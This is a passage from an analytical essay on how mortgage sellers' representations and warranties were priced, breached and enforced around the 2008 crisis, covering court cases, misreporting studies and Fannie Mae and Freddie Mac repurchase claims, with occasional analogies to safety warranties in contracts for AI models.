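A promise also weakens when the company behind it has little money. Marjan Riggi of Moody's called the warranties "a small but important protection against losses" in January 2005, and wrote that their value depended on the seller's ability and willingness to pay. Moody's generally accepted sellers with investment-grade credit ratings. For weaker ones it preferred, among other things, capital equal to at least 0.5% of the loans they had securitised (sold into bonds) over two years. In 2008 it required 1% of one year's sales. For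 a lender that securitises a steady $10 billion a year, both tests require $100 million. If buyers returned 1% of two years' loans, and the lender could resell them for only half their balance, it would lose the whole $100 million.

More than 100 nonbank lenders with thin margins collapsed after losing their funding in 2007. Such lenders regained market share after the crisis, partly because large banks feared more repurchase demands. McCoy and Wachter saw no evidence that investors paid less for loans from poorly capitalised sellers. If investors don't pay less, a seller with little to lose can make the same promise as a large bank and get the same price for its loans.

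### An attempt at standard terms

The American Securitization Forum tried to repair private-label contracts after the crash. It finalised a set of model representations and warranties in December 2009 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *ASF Finalizes Model Reps & Warranties as Better Option to Align Interests*, 2009) and published principles for enforcing them in 2011. Deutsch told National Mortgage News that the model's coverage of fraud was probably one of the biggest differences from the promises then in use. The model also made a concession to lenders, who would still have to buy back a loan that went bad within three months unless the borrower had suffered a serious misfortune such as losing a job.

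The model was voluntary, and parties could drop or soften any promise in it. It was meant to make departures visible so that investors could charge for them. Kelbaugh told American Banker that Moody's might refuse a deal its highest rating, or any rating, if the seller qualified too many promises. But when the forum released the model, nobody had sold a private-label bond backed by new mortgages for more than a year, so there was no active market in which to apply the standard or carry out the threat.

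Kelbaugh and Forster had pointed out that mortgage bonds historically made nobody responsible for looking for breaches, and the 2011 principles addressed this gap. Under the principles, an event such as delinquencies passing a set threshold would trigger a review. An independent reviewer with access to the loan files would then advise the trustee whether to demand repurchase, and a binding process would settle any dispute. These measures raise q, the buyer's chance of a successful claim in the deterrence formula.

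Deutsch told Congress that these reforms were better than a new rule that would make issuers keep 5% of a deal's risk, because a put-back leaves the seller with 100% of the risk. That is true of a loan the seller actually takes back. Across a whole pool, though, put-backs cost sellers more than a 5% stake would only if sellers end up covering more than 5% of all losses, including losses on loans where nobody broke a promise. The comparison therefore depends on how often buyers succeed in making sellers take loans back, which is the weakness the reforms were meant to fix.

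Promises in private deals still varied in the years that followed. Since 2010, American law has required rating agencies to report how each deal's promises compare with those in similar deals, as the American Securitization Forum (2010) explained in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That helps investors notice a weak promise but doesn't stop a seller from offering one. According to SLCG Economic Consulting, the rating agency Fitch judged the promises in one post-crisis JPMorgan deal "significantly diluted" by qualifying language and by expiry dates that applied even to fraud. Fitch accepted them because the loans were of high quality and had passed inspection. *RMBS 3.0* (2017), a later attempt at common standards by the Structured Finance Industry Group, was in its sixth edition by November 2017 and still treated warranties and their enforcement as its first main topic.

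In the AI supply chain, as in mortgage sales, the final buyer may have no claim against the original seller. Some private mortgage deals do solve this problem by assigning the seller's promises to the final buyer. In Redwood Residential Acquisition Corporation's *Assignment of Representations and Warranties Agreement* (2012), the company that had bought loans from a Tennessee lender assigned the lender's promises to the trust that would hold them. The hospital in the earlier example would get a similar claim against the model developer if the software company assigned it the developer's safety warranties.

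### Comparing the promises with other records

Sellers gave investors data on every loan, which economists could later check against independent records. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2013) compared the data for private-label loans with the borrowers' files at Equifax, a credit bureau, to look for two kinds of false statement.

The first concerned whether the borrower lived in the property. People are quicker to abandon an investment property than their own home, so a loan on the borrower's own home is worth more. More than 6% of the loans that sellers said were for the borrower's own home went to people who mainly lived elsewhere.

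The second concerned hidden debt. Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with a $160,000 mortgage and borrows the other $40,000 through a second mortgage. An investor who knows only about the first loan will assume the family has $40,000 of its own money in the house, when it has none. Among loans that sellers said came without a second mortgage, just over 7% had one under a narrow definition and 13.6% under a broader one.

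About one loan in ten had a hidden second mortgage, a false occupancy claim, or both. Borrowers with a hidden second mortgage were about 70% more likely to fall 90 days behind within two years than borrowers on similar loans without one, and those with a false occupancy claim were more than 60% more likely. Lenders charged somewhat higher interest on the misdescribed loans, which suggests they partly knew of the risk, but investors received no extra return for holding pools with more of them. The problem affected every major bank that sold these bonds. Piskorski and colleagues estimated that full enforcement of the promises could have forced sellers to buy back up to $160 billion of loans.

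Records can disagree because somebody made a mistake, so Piskorski and colleagues also examined the internal data of one large subprime lender (a lender to people with poor credit). Almost all the second mortgages they had flagged as hidden appeared in the lender's own records. That lender, at least, knew about the debt, and the false statement entered the data after it had made the loan. False occupancy claims came earlier in the process, possibly from the borrower or broker. The contracts held the seller responsible either way. But a lender can stop misreporting its own records far more easily than it can catch a borrower's lie, so a warranty should have had the most effect on hidden second mortgages.

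Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, found a much higher figure, with about 48% of loans failing at least one of three tests. They used property records and added a third test, which flagged a loan if a computer model valued the house at least 10% below the appraisal. Loans that failed at least one test were 51% more likely to become delinquent. In two-thirds of the cases with a hidden second mortgage, the same lender had made both loans.

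Most of the 48% comes from the appraisal test. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a later review of the research, put hidden second mortgages at about 10% of loans and false occupancy at about 7%, so the two together account for at most 17 percentage points. Federal Reserve economists objected in the Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013) that an honest appraisal will often differ from a computer's estimate. They also noted that Griffin and Maturana had left out refinanced loans, where false statements were much rarer.

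Honest estimates, however, should err in both directions. *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2021) found that 45% of appraisals for house purchases exactly matched the purchase price and almost none fell below it. Appraisals were also 5% higher than the computer's values on average. This is good evidence that appraisers aimed for the price the lender needed. Still, the 48% is better read as the share of loans with a warning sign than as the share with a broken promise, because an average gap of 5% does not prove that every appraisal more than 10% above the computer's value was false.

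The data also exclude breaches that appear only in the paper files, such as an invented income. Griffin cites studies of two banks in which borrowers asked for little documentation overstated their incomes by 7% to 25%. In a case brought by the bond insurer MBIA, a New York court heard evidence from the files themselves and found breaches in 51.5% of the loans. Griffin has a financial interest in such findings because he owns one firm that consults on mortgage fraud cases and another that is suing banks in such cases.

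### Loans that failed inspection

Besides relying on warranties, the Wall Street firms that bought and repackaged loans hired companies such as Clayton Holdings to inspect a sample before each purchase. Beal (2010), in *Testimony of Vicki Beal*, described the process to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crash. The client chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool. Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the lender's own guidelines and passed loans that met the guidelines or had some compensating strength. The client could waive a failure and buy the loan anyway.

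Clayton examined 911,039 loans, according to HuffPost. Credit Slips' *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…* (2010) reports that 255,802 of these, or 28%, failed, and that clients waived about 39% of the failures. The loans that nobody inspected mattered more than the waivers. Suppose 28% of a pool of 1,000 loans would fail, and the client has 100 of them checked. Clayton fails 28, of which the client waives 11 and rejects 17. The 900 unchecked loans include about 252 more that would have failed. The client ends up with 983 loans, of which 263, or nearly 27%, fall short of the guidelines, compared with 28% before the inspection.

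This sum assumes a random sample, but clients sometimes picked the loans that worried them most, which would raise the failure rate. Beal also warned that a failing grade did not mean a loan was likely to default. Some failures were serious, such as a missing appraisal, but others were as small as a credit score of 640 where the guidelines required 650.

The firms still learned a lot from these reports. Beal testified that clients used them to negotiate lower prices and broader warranties from lenders, and a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) made the same point about prices at the hearing. To Clayton's knowledge, neither investors nor rating agencies saw the reports. A bank could therefore get a discount on bad loans and then sell them to investors who didn't know about the problems. Griffin adds that banks admitted, in settlements with the Department of Justice, to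 waiving bad loans into pools. A cloud company that tests an AI model could likewise use the faults it finds to negotiate a lower fee without telling its customers about them.

### Did the false statements matter?

Federal Reserve economists Paul Willen, Chris Foote and Kris Gerardi attribute the crisis mainly to beliefs about house prices. In *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a post on the Atlanta Fed's Real Estate Research blog, they accept that sellers made false statements but deny that these did much damage.

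Willen and colleagues begin with a forecast that the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. The bank predicted that subprime bonds would lose about 17% of their value if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. Prices fell twice as fast, and losses on bonds from that period were on course to reach about 23%. Willen and colleagues argue that the forecast would have been much further out if lies had badly misled the market, and that investors understood what would happen if prices fell but thought a fall unlikely.

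They give two reasons why the lies did not make the forecasts wrong. First, sensible investors assume that some of what they cannot verify is false. Second, investors based their forecasts on how earlier loans had performed. If a tenth of past "owner-occupied" loans belonged to landlords, the default rate for that category already included the landlords' defaults. A forecast would go wrong only if lying became more common. By Griffin and Maturana's figures, false occupancy claims rose only from about 11% in 2002 to about 13% in 2006.

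Finally, they calculate the most that false statements could explain. Assume that investors believed everything, that 15% of loans were misdescribed, and that those loans were 1.6 times as likely to default. Defaults would then exceed the forecast by a factor of

(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 1.6) = 1.09

An investor who expected 8% of loans to default would see 8.72% default because of the lies. The default rate on subprime loans made in 2006 was about 40 percentage points higher than expected, so the lies would account for 0.72 of those 40 points.

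Willen and colleagues apply the factor of 1.6 to the 8% of loans that the investor expected to default. But if misdescribed loans were still 1.6 times as likely to default in the crash, the factor should be applied to the roughly 48% that actually defaulted, which gives a higher result. Griffin and Maturana's broader measure raises the result further.

| Source of the inputs | Factor | Points explained, starting from the 8% forecast | Points explained, working back from 48% defaults |
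|---|---|---|---|
| Piskorski and colleagues | 1.09 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Griffin and Maturana | 1.24 | 2 | 9 |

Even the highest figure, which counts every doubtful appraisal as a lie, is less than a quarter of the 40 points. Willen and colleagues are largely right on this narrow question. False statements about loans would have cost investors far less if house prices had not fallen.

Griffin disputes that the fall in house prices was a separate cause. He argues that lenders who misreported loans gave credit to people who could not afford it, which pushed up local house prices until they collapsed. Prices fell by 32.5% in ZIP codes with a lot of misreporting and by 5.4% in those with little. The sum leaves out any such effect. Griffin concedes that most studies of the crisis cannot cleanly separate cause from effect, and dishonest lenders may have gone where prices were already rising fastest.

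The two sides also appear to disagree about whether investors were fooled. Willen and colleagues think investors took lying into account, while Piskorski and colleagues found that pools with more lying cost no less. Both can be true if investors guessed the average amount of lying correctly but could not tell which pools had the most. In that case, sellers got no better price for being honest. Griffin reports that the lenders with the most misreporting gained market share fastest until 2006.

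### Whether the promises deterred bad lending

Whether false statements caused the crash is a separate question from whether warranties discouraged sellers from making them. Willen and colleagues' own evidence suggests that the warranties were a weak deterrent. They point out that a motivated loan officer could have caught false occupancy claims by checking public records, as Griffin and Maturana did years later. The contracts made the seller responsible for these claims even if it didn't know they were false, yet more than a tenth of the loans in Griffin and Maturana's data had a false occupancy claim. Griffin also cites research that found such claims were widespread in loans sold under stronger terms to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

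None of these figures shows how much lying there would have been without warranties. The nearest comparison is with loans that lenders kept, on which they gave no warranty but bore the losses. *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages* (Yavas and Zhu, 2024) found that lenders' data on these loans omitted more than 40% of second mortgages. Among loans with little documentation, the rate of misreporting was 47% lower for loans sold to private investors than for similar ones that lenders kept. So selling a loan cannot be the only reason for bad data about it. Buyers' checks and put-back rights may have reduced misreporting, or buyers may have turned away the loans with the worst records.

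A lender could also lower its standards without breaking any promise. The share of new lending that went to subprime and other non-traditional mortgages rose from 20% in 2003 to 50% in 2006, according to McCoy and Wachter. Many of these loans required little proof of income or let the borrower put off repaying the debt. If the lender described such a loan accurately and its own guidelines allowed it, the buyer had no claim, however likely the borrower was to default. This may help explain how lending got so much worse while the rate of false occupancy claims hardly changed. An AI developer that promises only to follow its own safety policy can likewise relax that policy without breaking its promise.

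## Mortgage lawsuits and the cost of proving a breach

A seller who made a false statement about a loan paid nothing for it until someone with the right to enforce the contract found the statement and proved it false. In private-label deals, the investors who lost money usually lacked that right. Most contracts contained a no-action clause, which generally left lawsuits to the trustee, a bank that administers the trust for a fee and loses nothing when borrowers default.

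### A claim that ran out of time

The New York Court of Appeals' opinion in *ACE Securities Corp. v. DB Structured Products, Inc.* (2015) recounts one claim. In March 2006 DB Structured Products, a Deutsche Bank company, sold 8,815 home loans into a trust, with HSBC as trustee. The contract excused the trust and its investors from checking the seller's promises and made repurchase their sole remedy. Defaults later cost the trust and its investors almost $330 million, and two investment funds tried to recover some of it.

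1. The funds needed votes. Only investors with at least 25% of the voting rights could act in the trustee's place, and the two funds together held 25%.
2. They needed evidence, so they hired a firm to re-examine some of the loans. It reported that 99% of those loans broke at least one promise.
3. They had to ask the trustee first and give it 15 days to act. In January 2012 they urged HSBC to make the seller take back the whole pool, and to get the seller's agreement to pause the legal time limit. HSBC neither sought the pause nor sued.
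4. The seller was entitled to notice of the breaches, and then to 60 days to fix a loan and 90 days to buy it back.
5. On 28 March 2012, six years to the day after the sale, the funds sued for $250 million.

The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, agreed that the case should be dismissed. HSBC said it first notified the seller on 8 February, so only 49 of the seller's 90 days had passed when the funds sued. HSBC tried to take over the case in September, after New York's six-year limit for contract claims had expired. No court tested the 99% figure, which came from reviewers working for the funds.

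If the case had survived, the trust would have needed the file on each disputed loan, an underwriter to redo the lender's work, and proof that each breach mattered. Suppose investors have an 80% chance of completing each of six steps: gathering the votes, getting the trustee to act, obtaining the files, redoing the underwriting, giving notice and proving that the breach mattered. Their chance of completing all six is about 26%, not far above the one in five used earlier to illustrate deterrence.

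### Rulings on time and notice

The New York Court of Appeals held that the six-year period for suing began on the day of the sale, rather than when the seller refused to buy the loans back, as HSBC had argued. The court reasoned that a false statement about a loan's condition on that day was already false, whether or not anyone knew, and that the duty to repurchase was just the remedy. In *Recent Developments in Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities Litigation*, Gottlieb, Levin and colleagues point out that New York law governs many of these trusts, perhaps most. They expected the ruling to end or shrink many cases.

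The court distinguished the mortgage case from a 1979 case in which a roofing company had promised to make any necessary repairs for 20 years. That was a promise of future service, so each failure to repair started a new six-year period to sue. An AI developer's promise to test every new version before release is similar, so a customer's time to sue would probably restart with each version.

Some mortgage contracts tried to delay the start of the time limit for suing. Under the contract in the New York Court of Appeals' *Deutsche Bank Natl. Trust Co. v Flagstar Capital Mkts* (2018), a claim would arise only after the buyer had discovered the breach, the seller had failed to fix it and the buyer had demanded compliance. An investor had a sample of the loans reviewed in 2013, and the trustee sued that August, six years and three months after the last loans changed hands. The court held that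 the clause could not postpone the start of the six-year limit. Parties may agree to a shorter limit when they sign the contract, but they can extend it only once a claim exists.

In 2019 the same court ruled that if a no-action clause barred an investor's suit, a trustee could not revive that suit after the deadline, even if the investor had filed on time, according to the Commercial Division Blog's *RMBS Trustee's Untimely-Filed Complaint Cannot Relate Back to Certificateholder's Suit* (2019).

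Steven Schwarcz, who disputes Lewis and Schwartz's view that breaches cost too much to prove, argued in a brief in *ACE* that six years was ample time to sue. It was ample for a buyer with one large stake, such as the bond insurer MBIA, which sent its first repurchase demand 27 months after its deal closed. The funds in *ACE* wrote to their trustee eleven weeks before the six years ran out.

Trustees also tried to avoid arguing over thousands of loans one at a time. HSBC, as trustee of several loan pools put together by the Japanese bank Nomura, alleged breaches so widespread that Nomura had broken a general promise that the deal documents contained no untrue statement. HSBC sought ordinary damages for this as well as repurchase. According to the Commercial Division Blog's *Split Court of Appeals Holds that RMBS Trusts Cannot Get General Contract* (2017), the judges assumed that the breaches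 were pervasive, but most of them held that the untrue statements were about the loans, so repurchase was still the only remedy. Judge Rivera dissented, reasoning that repurchase makes sense for a small number of bad loans but does not address a seller that knowingly includes them on a large scale. Hers is the better argument about deterrence, but the contracts made no exception for widespread breaches.

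The New York Court of Appeals' later ruling on notice, in *U.S. Bank N.A. v DLJ Mtge. Capital, Inc* (2022), did more to raise the cost of a claim. The trustee of a pool of more than 5,100 loans had sent DLJ, a Credit Suisse company, letters listing 1,204 loans it considered defective and demanding that DLJ buy back those and any others in breach. DLJ agreed to buy back about 40. After the trustee sued, its expert examined 1,059 loans and judged 783 defective, but 480 of these were not on the lists. The court held that the trustee had to identify each loan before suing, so its letters did not entitle it to recover on those 480. The trustee could still try to prove that DLJ had discovered those breaches itself, which would also oblige DLJ to buy back the loans under the contract.

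The majority reasoned that a seller with 90 days to act needs to know which loan files to review. Judge Rivera, dissenting again, compared the trustee to someone who buys 100 cars that the dealer has promised will have new tyres. The buyer finds used tyres on 20, reports this, and asks the dealer to fix any others. She thought the dealer would know perfectly well what the buyer wanted. She also quoted emails to or from DLJ executives, including one that described the company's "diligence process" as a "joke". Such an email is strong evidence of general carelessness, but it doesn't identify any particular bad loan.

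An AI buyer could face the same difficulty if its contract provides a remedy for each faulty output. A hospital, for example, would have to list every garbled transcript before it could claim for any of them. A clause that let the hospital give notice of a defect in the model would work better, because one notice would cover every transcript the defect had garbled.

### MBIA v. Credit Suisse

MBIA had guaranteed payments to investors in a Credit Suisse deal that closed in April 2007. The contract gave it the right to enforce the promises itself, so it needed neither votes nor a trustee. The pool held 15,615 second mortgages worth nearly $900 million, and loans making up 51% of that balance defaulted. MBIA told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had paid out more than $390 million. It sent the first of 48 repurchase demands in July 2009. DLJ, again the seller, refused, and MBIA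 sued in December. Judge Jennifer Schecter decided the case eleven years later, in the New York Supreme Court's *MBIA Ins. Corp. v Credit Suisse Sec. LLC* (2020). (Despite its name, New York's Supreme Court is a trial court.)

MBIA could not feasibly examine all 15,615 loans, so it relied on a sample of 400. Its expert underwriter concluded that 309 of these, or 77%, had a breach that materially raised MBIA's risk of loss. Credit Suisse's expert mostly criticized his methods instead of re-underwriting the loans. For each disputed loan, Schecter asked whether the evidence showed a breach, whether the breach significantly increased the risk of loss, and which expert was more believable. MBIA did not have to prove that the breach had caused a default.

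Many of the decisions depended on the share of a borrower's income that went to debt payments, which the usual limit set at 50%. One borrower's true figure was nearly 800%, which was plainly material. Another had overstated his income, but the corrected figure was still under 52%, so that breach didn't count. A missing document often didn't count either. Schecter accepted 206 of the 309 loans as defective, or 51.5% of the full sample of 400, and applied that rate to the whole pool, which implies about 8,000 defective loans. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about five percentage points either way, so reviewing the other 15,215 loans would have cost more and added little.

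MBIA still needed outside evidence of what borrowers had earned and owed, so its expert used employment databases, property records and bankruptcy filings. Credit Suisse called these sources unreliable, although it had used them itself to make the original lenders buy loans back. It had also opposed questioning the borrowers, the only other way to check. Some lenders had compensated Credit Suisse for defective loans, which it then put in the trust. At trial it argued that some of these loans were sound.

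The award excluded MBIA's losses on loans that met the promises. Schecter held that MBIA, by insuring against defaults, had agreed to bear the risk that sound loans would fail. If losses fell evenly across the pool, MBIA bore nearly half of them. She found compelling evidence that Credit Suisse had also given MBIA false information about its controls, but awarded nothing extra for it because the harm came from the same bad loans. Allegations of gross negligence did not increase the award either.

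Credit Suisse's economist argued that the defective loans had performed no worse than the others. Schecter rejected the comparison because nobody had checked that the 91 loans in the economist's "sound" group were sound, and because a third of the "defective" group turned out to have no material breach. This defeated the argument in court but left open how much the breaches had contributed to the losses.

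MBIA asked for $686.7 million plus interest, while Credit Suisse put the damages at $597.7 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse Ordered to Pay $604 Million in Mortgage Case* (2021). Schecter set the figure at almost $604 million in the New York Supreme Court's *MBIA Insurance Corporation v Credit Suisse Securities LLC* (2021). She calculated the debt as of October 2009, when the 90 days after MBIA's first demand ran out. American Banker's *Credit Suisse pays $600 million to settle U.S. mortgage case* reported that the bank settled for $600 million within weeks of the decision. There was no appeal.

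So Credit Suisse paid roughly what it would have owed in 2009, plus interest and its own legal costs. The contract set interest at three percentage points above a bank's prime lending rate, which made up for much of the delay. But a seller that refuses every demand might win, and if it loses, it pays little more than if it had honoured them at once. That may be one reason DLJ agreed to so few of the trustee's 1,204 demands in the other case.

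A clause that makes the loser pay legal costs changes this calculation. Assured Guaranty, another bond insurer, sued Flagstar Bank in 2011 over two pools with more than 15,000 loans. Its expert sampled about 800 loans and found material defects in over 75% of them. Gottlieb and colleagues report that in 2013 the court awarded Assured $89.2 million plus interest and ordered Flagstar to pay Assured's reasonable fees and costs, including the cost of repurchase demands made before the suit. The case took about two years, which shows that proof by sampling does not have to take eleven years.

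Both insurers won before the 2022 ruling on notice. Schecter had held that MBIA's first letter covered the whole pool, relying on a lower court's decision that the Court of Appeals later reversed. MBIA had named thousands of loans in its letters, some before it sued and some after. Under the 2022 rule, it could have recovered only on loans it named before suing, unless it proved that DLJ had discovered the other breaches itself. A buyer can still use a sample to estimate how many of the loans it named were defective. But to claim on the whole pool, it may first have to examine nearly every file, an expense that sampling was supposed to avoid.

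### The Countrywide settlement

Ordinary investors did organise against Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that Bank of America had taken over. Twenty-two institutional investors hired one law firm, Gibbs & Bruns, to pursue claims over 530 trusts, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Bank of New York Mellon Criticized for Its Role* (2013). In June 2011 Bank of America agreed to settle for $8.5 billion. The trustee, Bank of New York Mellon, signed on behalf of every investor and asked a New York court to approve the deal under a trust procedure that would make it binding on them all. A single case could settle claims in all 530 trusts, and investors who had contributed nothing would share the money.

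It also meant that investors who thought $8.5 billion too little could not opt out. The insurer AIG, the Federal Home Loan Bank of Pittsburgh and Chicago's police pension fund were among the respondents in the New York Supreme Court's *Matter of Bank of N.Y. Mellon* (2014). The attorneys general of New York and Delaware also intervened, and dropped their opposition only in May 2013, according to the Lincoln Daily News. The judge approved the deal, with one exception, in January 2014. An appeals court removed that exception in 2015, according to National Mortgage News' *B of A Can Put Countrywide Behind It*. Investors then disagreed about how to divide the money, and in February 2016 the trustee asked the court for instructions, according to Orrick's *RMBS Trustee Seeks Court Guidance on Distribution of Settlement Proceeds*. The court cleared the payout that May, nearly five years after the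 agreement, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Payout from $8.5 Billion BofA Settlement Cleared, UBS Seeks MBS Suit Dismissal* (2016).

The trusts had issued $424 billion of bonds, according to the law firm Orrick, so the settlement came to 2% of the amount issued. It covered a larger share of the losses, because investors did not lose everything. If the trusts lost 20% of the amount issued, for example, the settlement covered 10% of the losses. Part of the money also settled investors' claims about missing loan documents and about how Bank of America had collected payments and handled foreclosures.

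By organising, a group of investors got billions of dollars without proving thousands of breaches at trial. But it took 22 large institutions and a defendant rich enough to pay. A settlement for a whole group also gives the seller little reason to be careful with any one loan, because the seller pays a negotiated sum that reflects the average quality of its loans and the odds of losing in court.

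### Cheap and costly proof

A payment record is enough to prove that a borrower missed one of the first three payments, but an inflated appraisal is among the most expensive breaches to prove. The buyer has to show either what a house was worth on a date years earlier or that the appraiser broke professional standards, and the seller can find an expert who disagrees.

The promises in MBIA's contract fell between these extremes. Credit Suisse had promised that the data in the loan schedule were true and that the original lender had followed its own underwriting rules. Suppose a borrower claimed to earn $100,000 a year, and later records show that he earned $30,000. The records prove that the schedule was wrong, whoever was to blame, but not that the lender broke its rules, because it might have made every required check and been deceived. The buyer can prove a violation of the rules only with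 evidence of what the underwriter did at the time. MBIA had tried and failed to get a promise that the loans were free of fraud, which Schecter thought might have brought it a faster recovery, but the promise about the data gave it some of the same protection.

| Promise | What the buyer must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower will make the first three payments | A missed payment | Payment record |
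| The data about the loan are true | A materially false figure | Employment, credit and property records |
| The lender followed its own rules | What the underwriter did or failed to do | The loan file and the rules in force that day |
| The appraisal met professional standards | A fault in the appraiser's judgement | Competing experts |

In an AI contract, an agreed test of drug names is like the payment record, because the customer can run it. A claimed score on a public safety test is like the loan data, because an outsider could repeat the test if the developer kept that version of the model available. To disprove "Developer followed its safety policy", the customer would need the policy as it stood at the time and the developer's internal records. A promise that the model is "reasonably safe" would probably lead to a dispute between experts.

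The customer therefore has the best chance of enforcing a specific statement of fact that it can check without the developer's help, in a contract that lets it sue the developer directly, prove its case from a sample and recover its legal costs. But the promises whose breaches are cheapest to prove cover the fewest problems. For example, if a borrower with an invented income makes three payments and defaults on the fourth, the loan's seller has not broken the early-payment promise.

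## Mortgage repurchase claims before, during and after the crash

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could demand repurchase without a trustee or an investor vote, and they collected tens of billions of dollars. But they collected the money between 2009 and 2015, years after the worst loans were made, between 2005 and 2007.

### Few claims while prices rose

While house prices were rising, a false statement about a loan rarely cost the loan's owner anything. Suppose a borrower with an invented income buys a $200,000 house with a $190,000 loan and runs out of money a year later. If the house is now worth $220,000, the borrower can sell it or refinance and repay the investor in full. The investor would gain nothing by paying to prove that the income was false. According to McCoy and Wachter, no one uses a right to return loans while prices are rising, but everyone uses it once prices have fallen.

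Borrowers were falling behind well before house prices fell. The table, from Federal Reserve data that McCoy and Wachter collected, shows the share of adjustable-rate loans that were at least 90 days overdue or in foreclosure. Alt-A borrowers had better credit than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of income.

| Type of loan | July 2005 | July 2006 | July 2007 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
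| Subprime | 5.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 20% |
| Alt-A | 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 6% |

The subprime figure rose by almost half in the year to July 2006. Repurchase demands also began to rise that year, mainly over borrowers who had missed one of their first payments, but the demands remained modest. In early 2007 house prices fell nationwide for the first time since the Great Depression. Borrowers in trouble could no longer avoid default by selling or refinancing, and repurchase demands surged.

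### Lenders that could not pay

By then many of the lenders were failing. More than 100 nonbank lenders collapsed, and their promises became close to worthless. Repurchase demands had helped bring down some of these lenders, including New Century, a large subprime lender.

Repurchase demands are especially dangerous to a lender with little capital because it has to pay the whole balance of each loan in cash. Suppose a lender with $100 million of capital must buy back $300 million of loans, which it could resell for $220 million. It could survive the $80 million loss, but it needs the $300 million immediately. If nobody will lend it the money, it fails. The buyers who claimed first have been paid, and the rest must seek payment alongside its other creditors.

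The wave of claims therefore raised one term in the deterrence formula, q (the buyer's chance of a successful claim), and lowered another, s (the seller's chance of being able to pay).

### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recovered

From January 2009 to September 2015, the two companies collected $76.1 billion from more than 3,000 other companies, according to McCoy and Wachter. That was more than double what the rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated in 2011. The two companies withdrew or stopped pursuing another $61.9 billion of demands, so they collected on about 55% of the combined total. When they settled, they accepted much less for each loan than they had paid for it.

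The totals are large partly because the two companies bought so many loans. In a sample of their deals, claims came to less than 2% of the original balances. If a lender lost 40% of the balance on each loan it took back, claims on 2% would cost it 0.8% of the total balance it had sold. The sample covered fixed-rate loans with full proof of income, which were among the safest, so the claim rate on riskier loans was probably higher.

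Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also bought private-label securities as investments. Their regulator sued 18 financial institutions over these investments under securities law instead of relying on repurchase clauses. It had collected $18.2 billion in settlements by the end of 2014.

The two companies did better than private investors partly because they had standard terms and their own staff to review loan files. They also had government support from September 2008, when their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took control of both because mortgage losses threatened to make them insolvent. FHFA had a legal duty to preserve their assets, which gave it a reason to press claims.

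Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could also stop buying from a lender. In 2010 they made up 70% of the market in which lenders sell their loans, and Ginnie Mae, a government agency, supported another 26%. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both refused to deal with a lender, it had almost nowhere else to sell an ordinary loan. The threat is also easy to use, because the buyer doesn't have to prove a breach in court.

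The threat was weaker during the boom because lenders could sell their loans to Wall Street instead. Private-label deals took a growing share of the market from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until 2006. The two companies therefore had the least power over lenders when lending standards were falling fastest. FHFA still makes the threat. In April 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, said it would focus on adding "bad actors" to its list of suspended companies, according to Ivey (2025).

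### The claims Freddie Mac did not make

A buyer that depends on a seller may hesitate to use its rights. The best evidence comes from the FHFA inspector general's *Evaluation of the Federal Housing Finance Agency's Oversight of Freddie Mac's Repurchase* (2011). Freddie Mac typically didn't check loans for defects before buying them, so its main protection was the right to return bad ones.

Freddie Mac closely reviewed loans that ran into trouble within two years. It looked at later defaults only if the borrower had missed payments early or if there were signs of fraud or an inflated valuation. Its managers reasoned that someone who had paid reliably for two years and then stopped had probably lost a job or suffered some other misfortune, which would not be the lender's fault.

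The rule suited older loans, such as those Freddie Mac bought in 2001, which had fewer foreclosures as they aged. Loans it bought in 2006 had far more foreclosures in their third, fourth and fifth years than in their first two. An FHFA examiner who noticed this in March 2010 blamed loans with low initial payments that later jumped. A borrower with an invented income could afford the low payments for years, so the false statement would become apparent only after Freddie Mac had stopped checking. Freddie Mac's staff blamed falling house prices instead. The inspector general considered the cause irrelevant, because Freddie Mac would not find defects in loan files it did not review.

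By June 2010, the rule had excluded from review more than 93% of that year's foreclosures on loans from 2005 and 2006. Freddie Mac had left more than 300,000 foreclosed loans from 2004 to 2007 unreviewed, and borrowers owed more than $50 billion on them. Many were probably sound, but Freddie Mac considered between 18% and 23% of the troubled loans from 2006 to 2008 that it did review to be good candidates for repurchase.

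The examiner asked Freddie Mac to test a sample of the later defaults. A manager agreed in June, but nobody did the test that year. In July a manager said that reviewing older defaults was not the best use of limited staff. The examiner later replied that extra underwriters would "pay for themselves in the first week". Senior managers told the inspector general that another reason was the risk of losing business from Bank of America and other large lenders if reviews became stricter.

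In December 2010 Freddie Mac agreed to accept $1.35 billion from Bank of America to settle nearly all claims, including future ones, on 787,000 loans from Countrywide. That was about $1,700 a loan. To estimate what the two-year rule was costing, managers relied on 2,200 loans from all lenders, although Countrywide's loans had typically had 50% more breaches than average. When FHFA approved the deal on 29 December, one of its senior managers had never opened the email attachment containing the examiner's warning.

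Fannie Mae settled with Bank of America at the same time for $1.52 billion, but kept its right to make future claims. In January 2013 the two settled further buyback claims for nearly $12 billion, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OIG Flags Review Shortfalls in Fannie/BofA Deal* (2013). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought different loans, so the difference between their settlements doesn't measure what Freddie Mac gave up.

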